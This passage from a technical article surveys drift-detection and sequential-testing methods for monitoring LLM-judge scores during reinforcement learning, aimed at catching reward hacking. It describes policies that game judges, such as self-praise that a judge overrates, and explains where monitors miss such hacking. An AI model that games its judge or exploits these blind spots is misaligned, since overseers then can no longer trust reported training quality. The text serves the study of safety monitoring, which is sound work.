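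DDM fits judge scores poorly because it needs a stream of right and wrong answers. If an engineer counted each fail from a pass/fail judge as an error, reward hacking would lower the error rate, and DDM would update its minimum without raising an alarm. Counting passes as errors would produce an alarm whenever the policy improved. DDM is more useful when human labels are available and the errors are the judge's mistakes.

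ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, works on any stream of bounded numbers and adjusts how far back it looks. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) designed it, in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, so that users don't have to guess how fast their data change. ADWIN adds each new score to a window and tries many ways of splitting the window into an older part with $n_0$ scores and a newer part with $n_1$. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a bound $\varepsilon_{\text{cut}}$, ADWIN drops the oldest scores and checks again. To save memory, it groups scores into buckets of exponentially increasing size and stores only each bucket's sum and variance, as *Scalable Detection of Concept Drifts on Data Streams with Parallel Adaptive Windowing* describes.

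For scores between 0 and 1, the basic bound is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{cut}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4}{\delta'}}, \qquad m = \frac{1}{1/n_0 + 1/n_1}, \qquad \delta' = \frac{\delta}{n_0+n_1}.$$

It follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded values can stray from its expectation. If the scores are independent and their mean is constant, the probability that ADWIN drops data at any given step is at most $\delta$. (Over many steps, these probabilities add up.) With two parts of 500 scores and $\delta = 0.002$, we get $m = 250$, $\delta' = 2\times10^{-6}$ and a bound of 0.17. This is a large difference on a scale from 0 to 1, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible variance. A second version uses the observed variance $\sigma_W^2$ of the window:

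$$\varepsilon_{\text{cut}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{m}\,\sigma_W^2 \ln\frac{2}{\delta'}} + \frac{2}{3m}\ln\frac{2}{\delta'}.$$

With a variance of 0.01, the two terms are 0.033 and 0.037, and the bound falls to 0.07. Common implementations divide $\delta$ by the logarithm of the window length instead of by the length itself, which lowers the bound to about 0.05.

The second term does not depend on the variance, which makes ADWIN nearly useless on step averages. Even when a run of 100 steps is split into two halves of 50 averages, the second term alone is 0.31, so a jump of 0.05 in the mean score, which CUSUM detected in about three steps in the earlier example, would never trigger ADWIN. ADWIN works better on individual scores. If their standard deviation is 0.1 and the window already holds 5,000 of them, it detects a jump of 0.05 after about 480 new scores, or two steps of 256 scores each. But scores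 for the same prompt are correlated, so the guarantee no longer holds.

### Tests that compare whole distributions

A two-sample test reduces two windows of scores to one number, the test statistic, and compares it with its null distribution, which describes the values the statistic takes when both windows come from the same distribution. Some statistics have a known null distribution. For the others, a permutation test estimates it by repeatedly pooling the scores, splitting them at random into two windows of the original sizes and recalculating the statistic. After several thousand repetitions, the p-value is the share of recalculated values that are at least as large as the original.

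The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distributions:

$$D = \sup_x \big|F_{\text{old}}(x) - F_{\text{new}}(x)\big|,$$

where $F(x)$ is the share of scores in a window that are at most $x$. For independent continuous scores, the null distribution is the same whatever the shape of the score distribution. The critical value at the 5 percent level is about $1.36\sqrt{1/n_0 + 1/n_1}$, or 0.086 for two windows of 500. If the scores are normal, a shift of 0.22 standard deviations separates the two curves by that much, and the test detects such a shift at least half of the time. A simple comparison of means has an even chance at a shift of 0.12 standard deviations. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test makes up for this by also detecting changes in shape, but it is weak against rare ones. If a new trick affects 5 percent of outputs, the true gap cannot exceed 0.05,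 however much the trick raises their scores.

KSWIN applies the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to a sliding window. It usually keeps the last 100 values and compares the newest 30 with 30 drawn at random from the other 70, at a significance level of 0.005. With such small samples, the gap between the two empirical distribution functions must reach about 0.45 to trigger an alarm, which corresponds to a shift of 1.2 standard deviations for normal scores. KSWIN therefore reacts quickly to large changes but misses small ones. Because the draw is random, two runs on the same stream can give different alarms.

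Pearson's chi-square test suits scores that take only a few values. It counts how often each value occurs in each window and measures how far these counts lie from those expected if both windows had the same proportions. For windows of equal size, with $a_j$ old scores and $b_j$ new scores at the $j$-th value, the statistic simplifies to

$$X^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{C}\frac{(a_j-b_j)^2}{a_j+b_j}.$$

With $C$ possible values and large enough counts, the null distribution is chi-square with $C-1$ degrees of freedom. On a five-point scale, the 5 percent critical value is 9.49. The test treats the values as unordered categories, so it ignores that a 5 is closer to a 4 than to a 1.

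The energy distance takes account of the order. With $X$ and $X'$ drawn from the old distribution and $Y$ and $Y'$ from the new one, it is

$$2\,\mathbb{E}|X-Y| - \mathbb{E}|X-X'| - \mathbb{E}|Y-Y'|.$$

The energy distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical. For single numbers, it equals twice the area under the squared gap between the cumulative curves, so many moderate gaps can add up, whereas the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic uses only the largest gap. A permutation test provides the null distribution.

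The table compares these statistics using scores on a five-point scale. The baseline window has 500 scores, with 50, 100, 200, 100 and 50 outputs scoring 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 respectively. Relative to the baseline, scores move from the middle to both ends in the first recent window and shift upwards in the second. Brackets show approximate 5 percent critical values, and bold marks results that exceed them.

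| Recent counts for scores 1 to 5 | Change in mean (0.14) | Kolmogorov-Smirnov (0.086) | Chi-square (9.49) | Energy distance (0.013) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 100, 140, 100, 80 | 0 | 0.06 | **24.4** | **0.029** |
| 35, 90, 195, 115, 65 | **0.17** | 0.06 | 6.2 | **0.016** |

Kernel maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, extends the comparison to several numbers per output, such as separate scores for accuracy, tone and completeness. A kernel $\kappa(x, y)$ measures how similar two score vectors are, usually as $e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/b}$ with a bandwidth $b$. The statistic is the average similarity within the old window, plus the average within the new one, minus twice the average between them. All three averages are equal in expectation if nothing has changed. MMD can detect a change in how scores on different criteria vary together even when each criterion's distribution stays the same. The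 energy distance is a special case whose kernel is based on distance and needs no bandwidth.

A classifier two-sample test trains a model to tell old data from new, using half of each window for training and the other half for testing. If the windows come from the same distribution, the test accuracy should be close to 50 percent, and a binomial test checks whether it differs by more than chance. With 500 test examples, 54 percent is enough for significance at the 5 percent level in a one-sided test. A classifier adds little when each data point is a single score. It is more useful on the outputs themselves, where it can reveal what is new, for example that the policy has begun to praise its own answers. But a policy's text changes throughout training, so an alarm from this test alone is weak evidence of a problem.

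### What *Failing Loudly* found on images

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared several of these tests on two standard sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (objects). They altered the test sets by adding noise, rotating and shifting images, inserting adversarial examples, and removing part of one class. Each alteration affected 10, 50 or 100 percent of the images, and many came in three strengths. They ran the tests at a 5 percent significance level on samples of 10 to 10,000 images from the altered sets, over five random splits of the data.

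Raw images have too many dimensions for most tests, so Rabanser and colleagues first reduced them to a few numbers. The best method overall ran a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each class probability from an ordinary image classifier and divided the significance level by the number of tests. The table gives the share of simulated changes that each method detected.

| Method | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
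|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov on class probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on features from an untrained autoencoder | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Chi-square on predicted classes | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The first result is encouraging for judge scores, which are also low-dimensional summaries produced by a model. The drop from class probabilities to predicted classes shows how much information rounding can remove. Partial changes were hard to detect. When only 10 percent of the images were altered, the best method found 25 percent of the changes with 100 images and 54 percent with 1,000. Early reward hacking is similar because it affects only some outputs.

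Many of the changes Rabanser and colleagues detected were harmless. The official split of MNIST into training and test images triggered an alarm because the handwritten sixes slant slightly differently, which did not matter for recognizing them. To find out whether a change was harmful, they labelled the images that the old-versus-new classifier most confidently assigned to the new data, and measured the original model's accuracy on those. This required labels for only a hundredth to a thousandth of the sample. An engineer could choose outputs for human review in the same way. The study is limited as evidence for training runs because it used independent images and a single comparison with a fixed reference. It left streams with correlated time steps to future work.

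### Coarse scales, ties and ceilings

Judges often use far fewer values than their scale allows. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) asked GPT-5 to score responses to 5,000 chat prompts from 0 to 100, and it used only about 20 different values. Among pairs of similar responses to the same prompt, 66.5 percent had identical scores, although the reference labels tied in only 16.1 percent. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) makes a similar point about five-point scales, where one judge may use all five values and another effectively only three.

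Ties are also common during training. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models with eight responses per question and a judge that marked each rubric item as true or false. Over the first 80 steps, 26 to 38 percent of response pairs for the same question had identical total rewards. Having the judge return all its verdicts in one call raised the tie rate to 64 percent in the worst case, and in a third of the groups all eight responses got the same reward. Ratings from 0 to 10 reduced ties in all eight settings and produced the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons, so a finer scale may help training as well as monitoring.

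Ties make the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test too cautious, because its standard critical values assume continuous scores. For the five-point baseline in the earlier table, the standard critical value of 0.086 gives a false-alarm rate of about 0.6 percent instead of the intended 5 percent. A permutation test corrects this because the shuffled windows contain the same ties as the real ones, and it lowers the critical value to about 0.065. For MMD, Rabanser and colleagues make the common choice of setting the bandwidth from the median distance between data points. If more than half of all pairs are tied, that median is zero and the kernel is undefined. The engineer can avoid this by fixing the bandwidth in advance, for example at one point on the scale.

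Scores also tend to cluster near the maximum. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini graded its own answers to six benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 5 and gave the maximum in 78.9 percent of 2,284 evaluations. Some of these answers deserved it, but scores also depend on the judge. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two Qwen3 judges gave mostly scores near 10 out of 10 to a set of mathematical solutions, while two GPT-OSS judges spread their scores for the same solutions across the range.

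A ceiling limits how much reward hacking can raise the score. On one benchmark in the study by Kim and colleagues, the average was already 97.4 out of 100, so it could rise by only 2.6 points. When scores are this close to the maximum, nearly all the information is in the share that fall below it. Suppose the share of top scores rises from 79 to 84 percent between two windows of 500 scores. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap is 0.05, well below its critical value of 0.086, but a chi-square test on top versus lower scores gives 4.1, just above its critical value of 3.84.

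A different scale may spread the scores out, but changing it during a run also changes how the judge scores. When Kim and colleagues replaced the 0–5 scale with one from 0.3 to 0.7 and kept the answers, criteria and judge the same, the average score on that benchmark, converted to a common scale, fell from 97.4 to 88.3. Any change of scale therefore requires a new baseline.

Pairwise comparison is another way to avoid ties. Landesberg asked the same judge which response was better in each of 7,000 pairs, and the tie rate fell from 59.8 to 3.9 percent. Among pairs that had tied only because of the scoring, the judge chose the response with the better reference label 78.5 percent of the time. A monitor could store one baseline output for each prompt and have the judge compare each new output with it, showing the two in random order. If nothing has changed, new outputs should win half of the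 decided comparisons. This method requires extra judge calls, and a judge that overrates self-praise may overrate it in comparisons too.

### Prompts in the two windows

Much of the variation in judge scores comes from the prompts. In Landesberg's data, 74 percent of the variance lay between prompts and 26 percent between responses to the same prompt. His responses came from several differently configured models, so the shares will differ in a training run, but an engineer can easily measure them there.

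If the two windows contain different prompts, treating all scores as independent causes false alarms, as it does with CUSUM. Suppose each window has 512 scores, from 64 prompts with 8 outputs each. With Landesberg's shares, those 512 scores carry about as much information about the mean as 83 independent ones. A comparison of means at the 5 percent level that treats all 512 as independent would raise a false alarm 43 percent of the time. A permutation test that shuffles individual scores has the same flaw, so the test must shuffle whole prompts, with each prompt's outputs kept together.

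If the same prompts appear in both windows, the engineer can pair them by subtracting each prompt's average score in the old window from its average in the new one, then testing whether these differences are centred on zero. The permutation version flips the sign of each difference at random, which is the same as swapping the prompt's old and new scores. The same swapping works for the energy distance and MMD. With 500 prompts and one output per prompt in each window, an unpaired comparison of means needs a difference of 0.12 standard deviations to reach significance. With Landesberg's shares, the paired test needs only 0.06. An unpaired test would need almost four times as many prompts to reach significance at that difference.

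Many training runs use each prompt only once or twice, so few prompts appear in both windows. The next best option is stratifying, in which the engineer groups prompts by type and difficulty, compares scores within each group and combines the differences with fixed weights. For example, suppose mathematics prompts average 0.5 and writing prompts 0.8 in both windows. If the share of mathematics falls from 50 to 40 percent, the overall mean rises from 0.65 to 0.68, but the stratified difference is zero because neither group's average has changed. With stratification, a permutation test should shuffle prompts only within their group.

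### The variance and dip rules in rlwatch

Some training monitors use simpler rules, such as the two that *Reward hacking proxy* documents for rlwatch, a Python package that monitors reinforcement learning runs. Both assume that when a policy learns a trick, only some outputs use it, so rewards spread out or form two clusters.

The variance rule skips the first 50 steps, then fixes its baseline at the average variance of the next 20. It issues a warning when a step's variance exceeds three times the baseline and a critical alert at six times. The second rule collects up to 200 individual rewards and applies Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far their cumulative distribution is from the nearest single-peaked one. It issues a warning when the p-value is below 0.05. The documentation gives no false-alarm rate for either default and reports no trial on recorded reward hacking. It recommends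 raising the variance multiplier for rewards that naturally vary a lot.

Whether the variance rule can work depends on how much ordinary scores vary. In the earlier example, a judge scores self-praise 0.5 too high. If a share $q$ of outputs contains self-praise, this adds $0.25\,q(1-q)$ to the variance. When ordinary scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance triples once $q$ reaches about 9 percent, which would be an early warning. When their standard deviation is 0.2, the variance never triples at any $q$. The variance also falls back towards its old level once nearly all outputs contain self-praise.

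For a pass/fail judge with pass rate $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which cannot exceed 0.25, so it can triple only if the pass rate starts below about 9 percent or above about 91 percent. In the lower range, genuine learning also triggers the rule, since a rise in the pass rate from 2 to 7 percent more than triples the variance. The rule is also weak in short runs because the baseline isn't complete until step 70. A run of 100 steps has only 30 monitored steps, and any hacking that begins before step 70 can become part of the baseline.

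The dip test is unreliable on coarse scales. A single-peaked distribution can have a jump in its cumulative curve only at the peak, while scores on a five-point scale produce a jump at every value. The baseline in the earlier table has one clear peak at 3, yet its dip is at least 0.1. The critical value for 200 scores is about 0.034, so the test would almost certainly report more than one peak. Adding a random number between −0.5 and 0.5 to each score removes this artefact. Two clusters may still reflect only a mix of easy and hard prompts, so it is better to subtract each prompt's baseline average before running the test.

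## Checking after every batch without inflating false alarms

A two-sample test at the 5 percent level has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if an engineer runs it once, at a time fixed in advance. A training monitor runs it after every batch, and each run is another chance for a false alarm.

### How the error rate grows

In 1969 Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated this effect for an ordinary 5 percent test repeated at regular intervals on all the data so far. The table combines their figures as reported in the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* and Ludbrook's *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*.

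| Number of looks | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alarm | 5% | 14% | 19% | 25% | 32% | 37% | 53% |

In *Interim Analyses of Survival Data in Cancer Clinical Trials*, Skovlund (1998) simulated 10,000 trials and also found a false alarm rate of about 14 percent after five looks. The rate rises more slowly for pass/fail data (11 percent after 20 looks), partly because no run of fewer than six verdicts can reach significance in a two-sided test. The growth slows with more looks because each look reuses the data from earlier ones. A test that compares a fresh window each time loses some of this protection, and 20 independent tests would give at least one false alarm 64 percent of the time.

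Clinical researchers correct for repeated looks at the data by using a stricter significance level at each one. For five looks, Pocock's method tests at 1.6 percent every time. O'Brien and Fleming's method starts with an extremely strict level and loosens it to 4.2 percent by the last look. In Skovlund's simulations, Pocock's correction lowered the chance of detecting a real difference from 80 to 72 percent, while O'Brien and Fleming's barely lowered it.

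Both methods require a fixed number of looks. Later versions allow a flexible schedule, but the decision to look must not depend on the data, and engineers tend to look when a curve seems odd. An engineer can also divide the 5 percent among an unlimited number of looks, for example in proportion to $1/i^2$ for the $i$-th look, but the hundredth look then has a significance level of only 0.000003. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, tried this correction on simulated pass/fail data in batches of 25. A betting-based method gave tighter bounds than the correction at every sample size and allowed a look after every observation.

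### Betting against the baseline

Suppose a judge passes half of all outputs in the baseline period. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets before each verdict that the pass rate has risen. Let $s_t$ be 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Each verdict multiplies the wealth by

$$L_t = 1 + 0.4\,(s_t - 0.5),$$

which is 1.2 for a pass and 0.8 for a fail. If the pass rate is still 0.50, the factor averages exactly 1, so the bet is fair. The wealth after $t$ verdicts is $W_t = L_1 L_2 \cdots L_t$, and its expected value stays at 1. If the pass rate is below 0.50, the expected value falls.

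Large wealth is therefore evidence against the baseline. Imagine that the bettor stops as soon as the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$. Fair bets can't make the expected wealth at that moment greater than 1. But every alarm leaves the bettor with at least $1/\alpha$, so the probability of an alarm can be at most $\alpha$:

$$\mathbb{P}(W_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t) \le \alpha.$$

This is Ville's inequality, from 1939. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is 20, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5 percent, however long the stream runs and however often the engineer checks it. This wealth is an e-process, a nonnegative quantity whose expected value under the baseline is at most 1 no matter when someone decides to stop.

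Now let the pass rate rise to 0.60. The average change in log wealth per verdict is

$$0.6\ln 1.2 + 0.4\ln 0.8 \approx 0.020.$$

The threshold is $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$ on this scale, so an alarm takes about 149 verdicts. No other fair bet grows faster here, because 1.2 and 0.8 are the likelihood ratios of a pass and a fail for pass rates of 0.60 and 0.50. The bet is too large for smaller changes, and at any pass rate below 0.55 the log wealth falls on average, as a CUSUM does when the shift is smaller than its allowance. An engineer who doesn't know the size of the change can split the initial wealth equally among ten bets of different sizes. The total wealth is then at least a tenth of what the best bet would have earned with all of the initial wealth, a loss of at most 2.3 in log wealth.

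The same method works for any score between 0 and 1. With a baseline mean of $\mu_0$, the factor is $1 + \lambda(s_t - \mu_0)$, and $\lambda$ may depend on all earlier scores as long as the factor cannot become negative. The scores can have any distribution and may depend on one another, provided that each score's expected value, given the earlier scores, is at most $\mu_0$.

Several outputs for the same prompt break this last condition. Suppose half of all prompts are easy and pass at a rate of 0.9, and half are hard and pass at a rate of 0.1. The overall rate is 0.50, but eight separate bets on one prompt's outputs multiply the expected wealth by $(1.16^8 + 0.84^8)/2 \approx 1.76$, even though neither the judge nor the policy has changed. The engineer should instead place one bet on each prompt's average. With the within-prompt correlation of 0.5 used earlier, this detects a rise from 0.50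 to 0.60 after about 105 prompts, or between three and four steps of 32 prompts. Betting on the average of the whole step would also be valid, but it would take about 17 steps even with the largest permitted $\lambda$.

The baseline must also be right. If the true baseline rate is 0.52 and the engineer uses 0.50, the guaranteed limit on false alarms rises from 5 to about 17 percent. If the true rate is above 0.55, a false alarm is certain in the long run. An estimate from 400 independent verdicts has a standard error of 0.025, so an error of 0.02 is common. Betting against an upper confidence limit for the baseline is safer but detects drift more slowly.

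*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared two e-process monitors with a single calibrated threshold. All three used a verifier model's scores to flag wrong mathematical solutions while another model was still writing them. The e-process monitors caught more wrong solutions but raised their alarms much later. One of them also exceeded its false-alarm limit for solutions by Mistral-7B at the two strictest settings. This may be because these monitors estimate the score distributions from labelled examples, and their bets are fair only if the estimates are good. The study covers errors within single solutions and doesn't test whether such monitors detect changes over a training run.

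### Waiting costs wealth, so bettors restart

A bet that is fair on average still loses log wealth while nothing changes. At a pass rate of 0.50, the average change per verdict is

$$0.5\ln 1.2 + 0.5\ln 0.8 \approx -0.020.$$

After 1,000 ordinary verdicts, the typical wealth is about a billionth of a unit. If the pass rate then rises to 0.60, the bettor must win back what was lost, and the alarm takes about 1,160 verdicts instead of 149. Every verdict before the change adds roughly one verdict to the delay. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) prove in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* that the delay for any constant bet grows in proportion to the time before the change. They also tested an earlier detector that adjusts its bets, and its median delay still grew about ninefold when the change came after 4,000 ordinary observations.

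E-detectors avoid this loss by starting a new bettor at every observation. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, combine the bettors either by adding up their wealth or by taking the richest one:

$$M_t^{\text{sum}} = L_t\,(M_{t-1}^{\text{sum}} + 1), \qquad M_t^{\text{max}} = L_t\max(M_{t-1}^{\text{max}}, 1),$$

both starting from 0. These are the Shiryaev-Roberts and CUSUM recursions, except that $L_t$ no longer has to be a likelihood ratio. Any factor whose expected value given the past is at most 1 will do.

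Setting the alarm threshold at $1/\alpha$ guarantees an average run length of at least $1/\alpha$, for the same reason as in the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure. Each new bettor brings in one unit, so with fair bets the sum grows by at most 1 per observation on average. The maximum is never larger than the sum, so it has the same guarantee but reacts more slowly at the same threshold. With a threshold of 10,000, the sum detects the rise to 0.60 in about 240 verdicts and the maximum in about 420. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend the sum when the engineer relies on the guarantee to set the threshold.

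One example monitors the point differences in the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball games from 2010 to 2018. It assumes that no difference exceeded 80 points and that the average before the change was at most −1. With a guaranteed average run length of 1,000 games, the alarm came in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team. The guarantee needs no assumptions about what follows the change. It also allows the timing of the change to depend on earlier data, which is useful for a training loop, where earlier scores help cause later changes.

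A guarantee on the average run length is much weaker than a limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. In a run of 10,000 verdicts (100 steps with 100 prompts per step and one verdict per prompt), a sum with a threshold of 10,000 raises a false alarm nearly 60 percent of the time. To limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole run, the engineer can let one bettor start at each step with a hundredth of a unit. The stakes then add up to 1, and Ville's inequality applies to the total wealth. The table gives approximate delays for a rise from 0.50 to 0.60.

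| Procedure | Threshold | Guarantee | Delay if the change comes first | Delay after 5,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bettor from the start | 20 | False alarm at most 5% ever | 149 | 5,200 (run ends first) |
| New bettor at every verdict, sum | 10,000 | Average run length at least 10,000 | 240 | 240 or less |
| New bettor at every step, stake 1/100 | 20 | False alarm at most 5% in the run | 375 | 375 |

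The extra delay in the last row comes from reducing false alarms. If we raised the threshold of the unweighted sum to give it the same 5 percent false-alarm rate over the run, its delay would increase to about 385 verdicts.

For a stream without a fixed end, the stakes must shrink over time so that their total never exceeds 1. A bettor who starts late therefore begins with very little, so the detection delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. Liu and colleagues prove that no procedure with a lifetime false-alarm limit can avoid this growth, even if it knows the exact distributions before and after the change. Their own detector, which uses slowly shrinking stakes, was two to five times faster than earlier betting methods at detecting changes that came after 4,000 to 8,000 ordinary observations in simulated data and corrupted photographs.

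### Bets on ranks

Conformal test martingales use the ranks of the scores instead of a known baseline mean. A martingale is a process whose expected next value equals its present value, like a gambler's wealth in a fair game. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (Volkhonskiy, Burnaev and colleagues, 2017) describes the three steps.

First, a rule assigns each observation a number $a_i$ for how strange it is. To detect rising scores, $a_i$ can simply be the judge score. The rank of the newest observation then becomes a p-value,

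$$p_n = \frac{\#\{i: a_i > a_n\} + U\,\#\{i: a_i = a_n\}}{n},$$

where $i$ runs from 1 to $n$ and $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the scores are independent draws from one distribution, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, even on a coarse scale. Finally, the bettor bets on small p-values. Any nonnegative betting function $g$ whose average over the interval from 0 to 1 is 1 gives a fair bet, and Ville's inequality applies to the product of the factors $g(p_n)$.

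In the five-point baseline from the previous section, 50, 100, 200, 100 and 50 outputs scored 1 to 5, respectively. A new score of 5 gets a p-value between 0 and 0.10, and a 3 gets one between 0.30 and 0.70. In the recent window whose scores had shifted upwards, 55.5 percent of p-values fall below 0.5. One of the betting functions in the study by Volkhonskiy and colleagues multiplies the wealth by 1.5 for p-values below 0.5 and by 0.5 otherwise. With this function the wealth shrinks, because growth requires more than 63 percent of p-values to fall below 0.5. With factors of 1.1 and 0.9, log wealth grows by 0.006 per score and wealth reaches 20 after about 500 scores, if every new score is compared only with the baseline.

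The choice of $a_i$ determines which changes the bets can detect. The other recent window in that example had the same average but more scores at both ends. Using the scores themselves as $a_i$ produces no excess of small p-values, but using their distance from 3 puts 62 percent of the p-values below 0.5. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) uses such martingales to decide when to retrain a model. In one experiment, all three of its martingales began to rise sharply soon after the change and reached about $10^{70}$, while another strangeness measure gave much weaker growth. For pass/fail data, *Conformal testing in a binary model situation* (2021) finds that existing conformal martingales work in simple cases but could be much more efficient.

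In training runs, conformal martingales can miss a change because they rank each new score among all scores so far, including those since the change. In the five-point example, half of the pool is new after 500 more scores. By then, the excess of small p-values has halved, and the best possible growth rate has fallen to about a quarter. Over an unlimited stream, this shift adds only about 3.0 to log wealth in total, barely enough for wealth to reach the threshold of 20. With a baseline of 250 scores, the total is 1.5, and even ideal bets would usually fail to raise an alarm.

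A slow rise has the same problem, because each slightly higher score joins the pool before the next one arrives. If the change happened before monitoring began, there is no change to detect because, as Volkhonskiy and colleagues note, all the observations come from one distribution. A conformal martingale started on a policy that is already reward hacking would treat the policy's scores as normal.

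Comparing new scores only with a fixed set of baseline scores keeps changed scores out of the comparison pool. But the baseline sample differs by chance from the distribution it came from, and a bettor could profit from that difference even if nothing has changed. Liu and colleagues therefore build on a method that charges a fee on every bet, in proportion to the possible error in the baseline. With 500 baseline scores and 95 percent confidence, the simplest version of the fee cancels the profit from any shift that moves the average rank by less than 6.1 percentage points. The five-point example moves it by only 4.2 points, so detecting that shift would take a baseline of more than about 1,050 scores.

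Conformal martingales also lose log wealth before drift occurs. Volkhonskiy and colleagues reset the log wealth to zero whenever it becomes negative, as in CUSUM. In their simulations, detection delays were close to those of methods given approximate knowledge of the distributions. The reset invalidates the lifetime false-alarm guarantee, but Shin and colleagues show that conformal bets fit into an e-detector, which provides a guarantee on the average run length instead. None of this helps with drift caused by training itself, which weighted conformal martingales try to account for.

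### Vovk's split into concept shift and label shift

An alarm from a conformal martingale shows only that the distribution has changed, not how. For data in which each observation has a label $Y$ that influences an object $X$, Vovk (2020), in *Testing for concept shift online*, separates evidence of label shift from evidence of concept shift. Label shift is a change in how often each label occurs, $P(Y)$, and concept shift is a change in what the objects with a given label look like, $P(X \mid Y)$. During an epidemic, for example, flu becomes more common (label shift), and a new strain may cause different symptoms (concept shift). This definition of concept shift conditions in the opposite direction from Webb and colleagues' class drift, which is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$.

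To test for concept shift, Vovk ranks each observation only among those with the same label, so changes in label frequency don't affect the p-values. To test for label shift, he gives every observation with the same label the same strangeness number. If the two tests break ties with independent random numbers, multiplying their wealth also gives a fair bet against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. The combined test's log wealth is then the sum of the evidence for each kind of shift.

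Vovk applied this to 9,298 images of handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, which were known not to be in random order. An earlier martingale that did not separate the two kinds of shift reached more than $10^{18}$. The concept-shift martingale reached about $10^{10}$, and most of its rise came in the last 2,007 images, which were originally a separate test set. The label-shift martingale alone ended higher than the earlier one, and the product of the two ended far higher. Vovk calls these results preliminary, and he chose the betting parameters partly because they worked well on this dataset.

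With judge scores, an engineer could use the prompt type as the label and the score as the object. A switch from mathematics prompts to writing prompts would then appear as label shift, while a change in scores within either type would appear as concept shift. This serves the same purpose as stratifying a two-sample test but allows a check after every score.

Human quality labels would separate the changes that matter most, reward hacking and honest learning. In the earlier example, the judge passes every good answer and any bad answer that contains self-praise. Reward hacking raised the pass rate among bad answers from 10 to 60 percent, which is concept shift. Honest learning raised the share of good answers from 50 to 70 percent and left the pass rate among bad answers at 10 percent, which is pure label shift. The two are harder to separate if learning also improves the remaining bad answers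 and the judge therefore passes more of them. This approach also requires labels for the policy's current outputs.

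## Why tests on scores alone cannot tell learning from reward hacking

Two hypothetical training runs start with a mean quality of 0.50 and no judge error. In run A, quality rises to 0.60 and judge error stays at zero. In run B, quality falls to 0.48 while judge error rises to 0.12. The mean score therefore climbs from 0.50 to 0.60 in both. If the mean also follows the same path in both runs, with the same noise around it, the two score streams have the same distribution.

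### The two-run argument

A test on scores alone is a rule that turns a score stream into either an alarm or silence. Two streams with the same distribution trigger any such rule equally often:

$$\mathbb{P}_B(\text{alarm by step } t) = \mathbb{P}_A(\text{alarm by step } t).$$

The left side is the detection rate for reward hacking, and the right side is the false-alarm rate on a run that went well. An engineer who limits false alarms to 5 percent will detect 5 percent of runs like B, and detecting 90 percent of them would mean false alarms on 90 percent of runs like A. A better statistic or more scores can't help, because the equation holds for every rule. An alarm also doesn't change the odds that a run is like B. If one run in five is like B and the rest are like A, one alarm in five comes from a run like B.

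The numbers in run B are plausible. Rubric judges fail mostly by accepting work they should reject, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on errors in automated graders. In *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), Gemini-3-Flash scored 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, on average, 0.17 higher than the reference labels on a 0-to-1 scale. Those conversations were fixed, so the result shows that errors of this size occur but not how quickly training can produce them.

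*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a stronger result for graders that pass or fail each output. The monitor may use the whole training record, including prompts, outputs, model parameters and gradients. The proof compares two cases with the same grader, one in which every accepted output is correct and one in which some are wrong. The training algorithm receives only the grader's verdicts, so correctness never affects an update. The record therefore has the same distribution in both cases, so no monitor can distinguish them.

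Let $p$ be the share of outputs that the grader accepts and $q$ the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. If the grader accepts every correct output, the share of correct outputs is $p(1-q)$, and it changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big[p(1-q)\big] = (1-q)\frac{dp}{dt} - p\frac{dq}{dt}.$$

The first term is the correctness gained when more outputs are accepted, and the second is the correctness lost when a larger share of accepted outputs is wrong. We can estimate $p$ from the scores, but not $q$. With a pass/fail judge, run B corresponds to $p$ rising from 0.50 to 0.60 and $q$ from 0 to 0.20.

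Moya and colleagues trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence, using a grader that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending. After 20 rounds of training, the grader accepted 99.4 percent of outputs on test prompts, but only 2.2 percent were correct. They also simulated simpler decision tasks in which 10, 30 or 50 percent of accepted responses were wrong at the start. Acceptance rose in all three cases. Correctness rose in the 10 percent case, rose and then fell in the 30 percent case, and fell throughout in the 50 percent case.

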